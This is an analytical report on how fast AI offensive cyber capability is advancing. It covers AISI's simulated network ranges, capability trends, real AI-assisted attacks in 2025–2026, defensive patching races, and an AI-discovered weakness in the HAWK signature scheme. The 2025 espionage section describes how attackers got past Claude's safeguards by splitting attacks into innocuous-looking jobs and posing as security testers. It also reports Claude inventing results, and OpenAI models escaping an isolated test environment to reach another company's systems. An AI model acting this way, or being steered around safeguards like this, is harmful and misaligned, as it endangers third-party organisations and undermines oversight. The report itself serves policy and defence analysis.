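Three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps and the average was 22, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If every step were equally reliable and errors were independent, an agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time would average only about 12 steps in its failed runs. Mythos Preview's failures therefore came later in the chain than they would under those assumptions, perhaps because some of the later steps are much harder than the rest, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

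By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, a version saved later in its development. It took over The Last Ones in six of ten runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two equally good versions would differ by that much about one time in four, so this result alone is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, which no model had done before. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure on Cooling Tower didn't show whether it could attack industrial systems.

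OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten runs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards such abilities as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If that is right, hacking ability can jump even in a model that its developer built for other purposes.

### Zero Energy

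In April, AISI said that undefended test networks would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated security software. The designers planted no route to the objective, so a model had to find its own.

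AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is probably higher than that.

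The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the range. Comparing the time to build a test with the time to pass it doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

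The agents received only the objective. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its earlier test networks. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests at the first attempt (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The NCSC published a response the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

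### What the tests leave out

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that make them refuse or limit help with hacking, so a member of the public using the released versions would not get the same help. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access.

A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI had not intended. They still had no login details, but AISI says they in effect started with a foothold inside the network. The chance of a complete attack is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over from there, and Zero Energy measured only the second. The Last Ones also measured only the second, but its starting access was deliberate. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two stages separately.

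Several other features made the network easier to attack than a real one. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The objective was narrow. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most organisations have. Its size could help or hinder an attacker, since a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

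The biggest gap in these tests is the lack of an active defender. Zero Energy had automated security software, but no person or AI system watched for the intruder or responded. The Last Ones did not penalise models for setting off alerts. AISI said in April that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy added stronger defences, but neither of these.

Speed would matter more against a defender who responds. If a security team noticed an intruder on the first day and needed 24 hours to shut it out, more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have finished in time, while most of GPT-6 Astra's would not. Both models had a perfect record on Zero Energy as AISI ran it, but their records against that team might have differed widely.

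Avoiding detection is also the skill that improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 percent of short evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51 percent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was thus about as good at avoiding detection as GPT-6 Astra, even though it failed every Zero Energy run and GPT-6 Astra never failed. This is a reason not to read the Zero Energy result as a forecast for well-staffed organisations.

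### A smooth trend and a sudden pass

Progress in hacking looks much steadier when measured by time horizons. Researchers estimate these much as METR does for software tasks, using either the usual 50 percent success rate or a stricter 80 percent.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024 at the 80 percent standard. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Clark reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, in a study with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The best models in that study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of a little over three hours at the 50 percent standard.

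The doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons. In mid-2025, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), a forerunner of the Lyptus study, put the best horizon at six minutes and the doubling time at about five months. At that pace, going from six minutes to three hours would have taken two years, but the best models in the Lyptus study came out less than a year later. Much of the difference is probably due to method, and Peters lists single-shot testing among the limitations of the earlier work. AISI has human timings for only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

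A model's success rate on a long task can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, even if its horizon grows steadily. Suppose a task takes a human expert 20 hours, as The Last Ones does, and the model has a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of finishing is then 2^(−20/h), where h is its 50 percent horizon in hours. If h doubles every 4.7 months, the chance of finishing rises as follows.

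| Months | Horizon (hours) | Chance of finishing | Expected takeovers in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| 4.7 | 5 | 6% | 0.6 |
| 9.4 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 14.1 | 20 | 50% | 5 |
| 18.8 | 40 | 71% | 7 |

In Lyptus's data, the horizon grew from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026, more than eight doublings. Under this formula, that growth raised the chance of finishing a 20-hour task from almost zero to about 1 percent. Four more doublings would raise it to 76 percent.

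Even so, the step in the table takes more than a year, and the real steps were faster. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Mythos Preview was taking over The Last Ones in April. This is partly because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. In June the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a seven-month lead means tasks nearly three times as long. In the table, that would raise a 6 percent chance of finishing to 37 percent, not far from Mythos Preview's three in ten. The match is rough, because Epoch AI's index does not measure task length.

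Epoch AI also explains why observers disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a jump. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good, rather than with the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations. Others relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. On newer and harder benchmarks, Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

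The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws is weaker. Companies with access to the model reported a surge of new flaws, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of them for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model is better at finding flaws mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. An attacker has to both find and exploit flaws, so a large gain in one ability can matter a great deal if the other is already good enough.

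The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview fit the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but had still crossed a threshold in cybersecurity. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* likewise describes a "dangerous threshold effect". AISI's puzzles could not settle the matter. Only six of them take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could no longer use them to find the limit of its ability.

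The jump in success rate on Zero Energy is harder to fit to a smooth trend. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol's real chance of success was as high as 20 percent and GPT-6 Astra's as low as 80, the formula above implies that the horizon grew about sevenfold between them, which would take 13 months at AISI's doubling time. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and less than five months later, by mid-November, AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra's successor.

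Progress may have sped up. AISI says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of a slowdown. Alternatively, Zero Energy may contain one or two steps that GPT-5.6 Sol can never do and the Astra models can do every time. This is plausible because Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model that could only apply known techniques might have had no way forward. When METR ran software tasks repeatedly, a model usually either always succeeded at a task or always failed, which also supports this explanation.

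Average scores on Irregular's short tasks would reveal little of this gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent. On finding and exploiting flaws, they scored 100 and 85 percent. The older model looks only slightly worse on these tasks, but on Zero Energy GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A chain of 32 steps, each 85 percent reliable, would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, although the short tasks are not steps of Zero Energy.

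### Better models, bigger budgets and better tools

In the April comparison on The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same number of runs and token budget, so most of the gap between them must come from the model. The same applies to the difference between the two Mythos checkpoints, which AISI cites as evidence that large changes in ability can happen without a new release.

A larger token budget also matters, but it helps a weak model little and a model near the threshold a great deal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Of five models tested on The Last Ones, three were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off early, apparently because it lacked some necessary ability. The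 newer Mythos checkpoint had also levelled off, but close to the end of the chain. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and newer models solved harder tasks more reliably.

Lyptus's data can be used to convert spending on tokens into months of progress. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 10 million tokens would cost about $23.

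Such a gain does not show up in a trend measured at a fixed budget. AISI's time horizons allow 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a cap the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 29 times as much. AISI found that models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when it raised the budget, and it now describes a model's capability as a curve over computing power instead of a single score. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. Breaking into a network gives that kind of feedback, because an attempt either opens the next machine or fails.

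The clearest evidence about integration comes from the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to tools, then closed the gap. A better setup thus changed the outcome without a better model. This was a single exercise by one firm, and Sonnet 4.5's early plateau suggests that some models are too far from the threshold for a better harness to be enough.

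AISI used a simple setup for its time horizons, and it considers the Zero Energy results a lower bound. It thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve those results, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

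## Cyber attacks on real organisations, and the defence

In September 2025, seven months before any AI model finished The Last Ones, attackers were using a weaker model to break into real companies and government agencies. Anybody could subscribe to the model, and the attackers had built a system around it in which people made a few important decisions and the model did most of the rest. Test networks like The Last Ones measure what a model can do alone, so attacks in which people help the model can start well before any model passes such a test.

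### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the main account of the campaign, attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. In the ten days after it noticed the activity, it banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

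The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The hacking tools were mostly free, open-source programs, and Anthropic describes the group's custom programming as "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

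The people and the model divided the work as follows. The times come from two examples that Anthropic gives.

| Stage | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered a target and started the system |
| Exploring | Mapped networks and listed services, for several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an attack on it (1 to 4 hours) | Approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
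| Spreading | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Approved their use on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2 to 6 hours) | Chose what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Passed some access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If people did the remaining 10 to 20 percent, one operator could do the work of five to ten. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimates that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people. Klein says the hardest part was building the system, which people did, and that an operator then entered a target and clicked a button.

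People also had to catch the model's mistakes. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work. CyberScoop counts at least four points at which a person checked the output before the attack went on. Such checks matter a great deal in a long chain of steps. If errors are independent, an attack with 32 steps, each 95 percent reliable, succeeds 19 percent of the time. If a person checks the work after every eight steps, notices every failure and can have a failed stretch repeated once, the success rate rises to 62 percent. This may help to explain how the group got into real networks when no model could finish The Last Ones alone.

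Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing defences can detect them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other victims recognise the same attacker, though Klein says the company shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders cannot tell which tasks AI sped up and which ordinary software could have done.

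Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets ten skilled hackers would have breached without AI. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a few people with AI can now do the work of a larger team, but weak evidence that they can do anything the larger team could not.

Anthropic has since found a similar pattern among less prominent attackers. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how they combine models and tools, rather than in technical skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases, up to August 2026. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced attack code, according to CyberScoop. The report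 covers the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, so it does not show how common such attacks are.

### A quiet summer and a busier autumn

The models of 2026 were much stronger, and in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Earlier in the year, Richard Horne, the chief executive of the UK's NCSC, said that Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about as many as the previous October. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) adds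 that most of them now came from hostile governments.

The share of known flaws that attackers use has also held steady. Clubic, a technology news site, reported in November that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck still put the exploited share near 1.4 percent. But if VulnCheck calculated the share the same way for both years, the number of exploited flaws about doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. These figures don't measure the number of attacks, since attackers can use one flaw for a single break-in or for thousands.

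The best models could certainly break into real organisations, since several did so by accident. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In a more serious case in July, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment that the company had believed was isolated, used a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, reject the press description of the models as having "gone rogue" and blame the people who relaxed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

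The number of deliberate attacks then rose. On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, free software that connects a model to hacking tools. Security testers originally developed these frameworks for their own work, and the most common is Artex. On 22 October the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly involved Artex and disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

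Switzerland's own National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first cases in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published on the same day as the British announcement. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five attacks, of which four had succeeded. Three of the five were against operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland includes electricity, water and telecoms suppliers, and two of those three succeeded. There were no major outages. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, notes that the first announcement had described every known attack as successful, and that nobody has explained the change.

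Four out of five is not the attackers' success rate, because organisations are much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. If the same agents had also failed against 1,000 other Swiss organisations, the agency might have received the same five reports. The figures do suggest that attackers no longer need to be a well-funded state group, though nobody knows who was behind these attacks. At the least, victims can no longer assume that an attacker is such a group.

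The attacks in Italy look more like a sudden change. Italy's national incident response team described campaigns in which AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The team did not say how much harm resulted. In Britain, some incidents interrupted internet-facing services and others only gave the attackers a foothold.

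### Why the rise was late and small

One reason is that organisations differ, so an attacker who becomes slightly better gains only a few more victims. Attackers compromise many organisations at once only when those organisations share a weakness, as PaperCut's users did earlier in 2026.

Few attackers could also do the integration themselves. The 2025 group had to build its own system. The strongest models came with safeguards and, in some cases, vetting of users, while the open-weight models were weaker. Public frameworks made integration much less of an obstacle, because anyone who downloads one gets the part that Klein called the hardest. The Swiss agency says the number of such agents reachable on the internet has almost doubled since October. That is a count of tools, not attacks, but it fits the timing of the rise that the British agency reported. The NCSC attributes attackers' lower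 costs largely to these frameworks, together with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones.

Finally, the attackers did not need new flaws. In the Swiss and British cases, agents used default or easily guessed passwords, login details that programmers had left in code, and known flaws that nobody had patched. The NCSC says the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, but they work faster, search more exhaustively and cost little to run. An attacker who can already find more vulnerable systems than they have time to break into would gain little from a model that discovers new kinds of flaws, and much more from one that exploits the existing ones unsupervised.

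Speed by itself is not new either. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) that spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million machines in 2017 through a single flaw in a very common file-sharing system. It involved no AI, and its effect was more abrupt than anything AI agents have caused so far. However, WannaCry could only repeat one method, and a built-in off switch stopped it from locking more than a couple of hundred thousand machines. The agents of 2026 try another known method when a defence stops them, so their victims do not all need to share a flaw.

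Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI does not yet create access where an organisation has sound basic security. Schütz says that an AI agent cannot get into a system without a flaw. They are right about this autumn's attacks, but the Hugging Face incident shows that their reassurance will not hold indefinitely. There, models found a previously unknown flaw, so no patch existed. Sound basic security protects against today's attackers largely because they are not using models this good.

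### Chismon's asymmetry

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will keep integrating AI faster than defenders. Martin reports that Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems always political.

An attacking agent can tell whether it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or fails, and malicious software either connects back to its operator or doesn't. Automated systems do well with such clear signals. A defending agent often lacks them. If it changes a firewall rule and no break-in follows, the rule may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one.

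An attacker whose attack fails can usually try again, but a mistaken defence harms the system it was meant to protect. A patch can cut off employees' remote access, and a new firewall rule can stop a company from taking orders. Chismon remarks that, to a company's board, a botched defence that takes down the company's computers looks much like an attack that does, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

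Attackers can have more reason than defenders to let their agents run unsupervised, even when the defenders' agents are far more reliable. For example, an attacker whose agents make 1,000 attempts and fail 99.5 percent of the time still gets into five organisations, while a defender whose agents take 1,000 actions and are right 99.5 percent of the time makes five mistakes on live systems.

Defence can be disruptive even when it goes well. The European Commission's spokesman said it had temporarily taken down several applications as a protective measure and that most were working again by 19 November, according to Cameron (2026), *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*. Some of the inconvenience to staff may therefore have come from the defence.

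The asymmetry has limits, because a failed attempt can alert the target. The NCSC describes the current frameworks as easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. The 2025 group wanted to stay hidden and kept people in charge of the riskiest decisions, much as Chismon expects defenders to do. His argument therefore applies best to criminals who do not care about being detected.

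Much defensive work does not touch live systems. A company can search its own source code for flaws and test a fix on a copy of its network. An agent testing a fix this way gets as clear a signal as an attacker does, since the attack that worked before the fix should fail after it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint effort with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems and improve threat detection. Chismon also wants defenders to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and to judge each further step by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield that will use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, but Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough is an unsolved problem. The asymmetry is therefore strongest at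 the last step, when somebody has to install a fix on a system in use.

### Project Glasswing and the backlog

Defenders have an advantage because a flaw stays fixed once a company has fixed it, while an attacker who relied on it has to find another. If defenders get the best models before attackers do, they can use the head start to find most of the flaws those models can detect.

This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview and gave it first to organisations that maintain critical software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that in June the company extended access to another 150 organisations in fifteen countries.

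The plan works only if flaws run out. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, which is some evidence that they do in well-maintained programs. But the 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 suggest that many remain in software as a whole. New code adds more, and the next model may find flaws that the last one missed.

It also works only if somebody fixes what the models find. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 with a fix and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent of the total had a fix, and at the same pace the rest would take 22 times as long as the first 217 did. The pace will probably rise, because a fix always comes some time after a report. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Still, AI has sped up discovery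 much more than repair. In the model by Cosandal and colleagues, defenders gain little by improving only the faster of these two steps, and that seems to be happening here.

### How long the window is

The defenders' head start lasts until attackers have an equally good model that nobody can take away from them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

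Tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had similar results. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated company network once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones without a single takeover, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind if the two sets of tests are comparable. It was further behind on a harder benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. This supports the view that attackers with open models are, for now, mostly limited to easy targets.

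With a lag of six to seven months, the head start that Anthropic's partners gained when they received Mythos Preview in April ran out around the end of autumn. The head start from GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every run, would run out around the middle of 2027. These dates are closer to the latest possible than to the most likely, because attackers do not have to wait for open-weight models. The 2025 group deceived a closed model, and other attackers buy access from illegal resellers.

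Whether 200 days is long enough depends mainly on how quickly software makers produce fixes. Suppose 10,000 companies use a program with a serious flaw. A defender finds the flaw with a new model on day 0, and attackers get an equally good open-weight model on day 200. Once a fix is available, half of the companies that still need it install it every 30 days. If the maker releases the fix immediately, about 100 companies are still exposed on day 200. If the maker needs 120 days, about 1,600 are still exposed. If the bug report is still in the maker's backlog on day 200, all 10,000 are.

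Releasing the fix also starts a much shorter race. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so an attacker needs the ability to exploit it but no advanced ability to find flaws. In the PaperCut case, agents were running code on a victim's machine in under four hours. In the example above, about 9,800 of the 10,000 companies would still be exposed one day after the release. The record patching of 2026 protects organisations that install the fixes, but it also helps attackers find targets among those that do not.

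The agencies' advice reflects the shorter race between patching and attack. The Swiss agency wants companies to install critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours, and after the Zero Energy result the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Even 24 hours would be too slow against the PaperCut attacker. Exposing fewer systems helps more, because an attacker cannot reach a machine with no internet connection, even if it is unpatched. Neither race applies to the weaknesses that agents exploited this autumn, because the remedies, such as a better password or a second login step, have been available for years.

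Governments can shorten the defenders' head start too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. According to Lawfare, the interruption lasted from 12 June to 1 July, about a tenth of a 200-day head start.

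The order did not affect anyone using an open-weight model, since nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI developer negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. A country that had to fall back on that reserve would have no head start, because any attacker could download the same models.

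## Codebreaking and mathematical proof

The attackers of 2026 mostly exploited mistakes that a system's owner can correct, such as weak passwords and unpatched programs. Codebreaking, or cryptanalysis, looks for weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. Such a weakness affects every product that uses the same method, and nobody can undo its discovery. Mathematical proof is similarly final, because a proved theorem holds for everyone. But mathematicians have no opponent, so comparing the two fields helps show whether abrupt effects require an opponent.

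### What a digital signature promises

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to produce the signature, a string of data attached to the message, and anyone can check it with the public key. The scheme is meant to ensure that nobody without the secret key can produce a signature that passes the check. Browsers use such signatures to confirm that a website is genuine.

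An attacker can always try to work out the secret key from the public one, so a public-key scheme is secure only while this takes too much work. Cryptographers express the work as a power of two. If a scheme has 128 bits of security, the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps.

Halving a scheme's bits of security halves the exponent in the number of steps needed to break it, so the number of steps falls to its square root. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would take about 11 trillion years to break a scheme with 128 bits of security, but 18 seconds to break one with 64 bits. If the number of steps had only halved, the attack would still take more than five trillion years.

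### The attack on HAWK

A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break most of the signature schemes now in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore runs public competitions for replacements, in which anyone may try to break the entries. HAWK, which an international team published in 2022, was one of the candidates. It was fast, and its signatures were only 555 bytes long. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the schemes that reached the third round on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation.

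HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK starts with a highly structured grid and disguises it with a transformation. That transformation is the secret key, and the public key describes the disguised grid.

The standard attack searches the disguised grid for unusually short lines between points. Each search takes roughly 2^(0.292β) operations, where β is the number of dimensions searched at once. The designers calculated that an attacker would need β = 452 against HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions intended for use.

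A better attack seemed possible by May 2025. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew one extra symmetry of the grid could halve HAWK's security bits. They knew of no such symmetry, so HAWK remained secure.

Claude Mythos Preview found a way to obtain one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. One theoretical computer scientist, who was not an expert on lattices, supervised the work and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and the published literature. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second found how to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

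The attack has three steps, which Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out in full:

1. Use the public key to calculate a second grid with half as many dimensions, 512 instead of 1,024. One of its shortest lines encodes the missing symmetry. Earlier attacks had used only one of the three mirror-like symmetries in HAWK's number system, and this step uses another.
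2. Find the shortest lines in the smaller grid. An algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, does this with searches in only 257 dimensions.
3. Use the method of van Gent and Pulles to turn the symmetry into a working secret key.

Reducing β from 452 to 257 cuts a single search from 2^132 steps to 2^75. The whole attack needs many searches, so its total number of steps falls by less. The times below are for the imaginary machine from the earlier example.

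| Estimate for HAWK-512 | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' estimate before the attack | 2^150 | 45 billion billion years |
| New attack, proven upper limit | 2^108 | 10 million years |
| New attack, less cautious estimate | 2^81 | 4 weeks |

The proven limit cuts the exponent by only 28 percent, and the less cautious estimate cuts it by nearly half. None of these figures includes the work of moving data in and out of memory, and Anthropic considers HAWK-512 still impractical to attack. Straznickas and Weis ran their attack on HAWK-256, a weaker version that the designers had published as a target for codebreakers, and recovered the secret key within a few hours on a single 96-core server.

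Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor that summarised the discussion on NIST's forum, another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored its security, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size and speed.

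HAWK was only a candidate and no bank, browser or phone depended on it, so nobody was harmed. The outcome also changed long before anybody could have forged a HAWK signature, because cryptographers reject a candidate once its safety margin shrinks too far, even if nobody can break it yet. Early rejection protects users only if somebody finds the weakness before the scheme is adopted.

### How much the AI added

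Ducas told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded, and Van Gent thinks in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. In Ducas's view, "The harder part is finding the right direction in the first place." Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, notes that HAWK's own team knew most of the ingredients.

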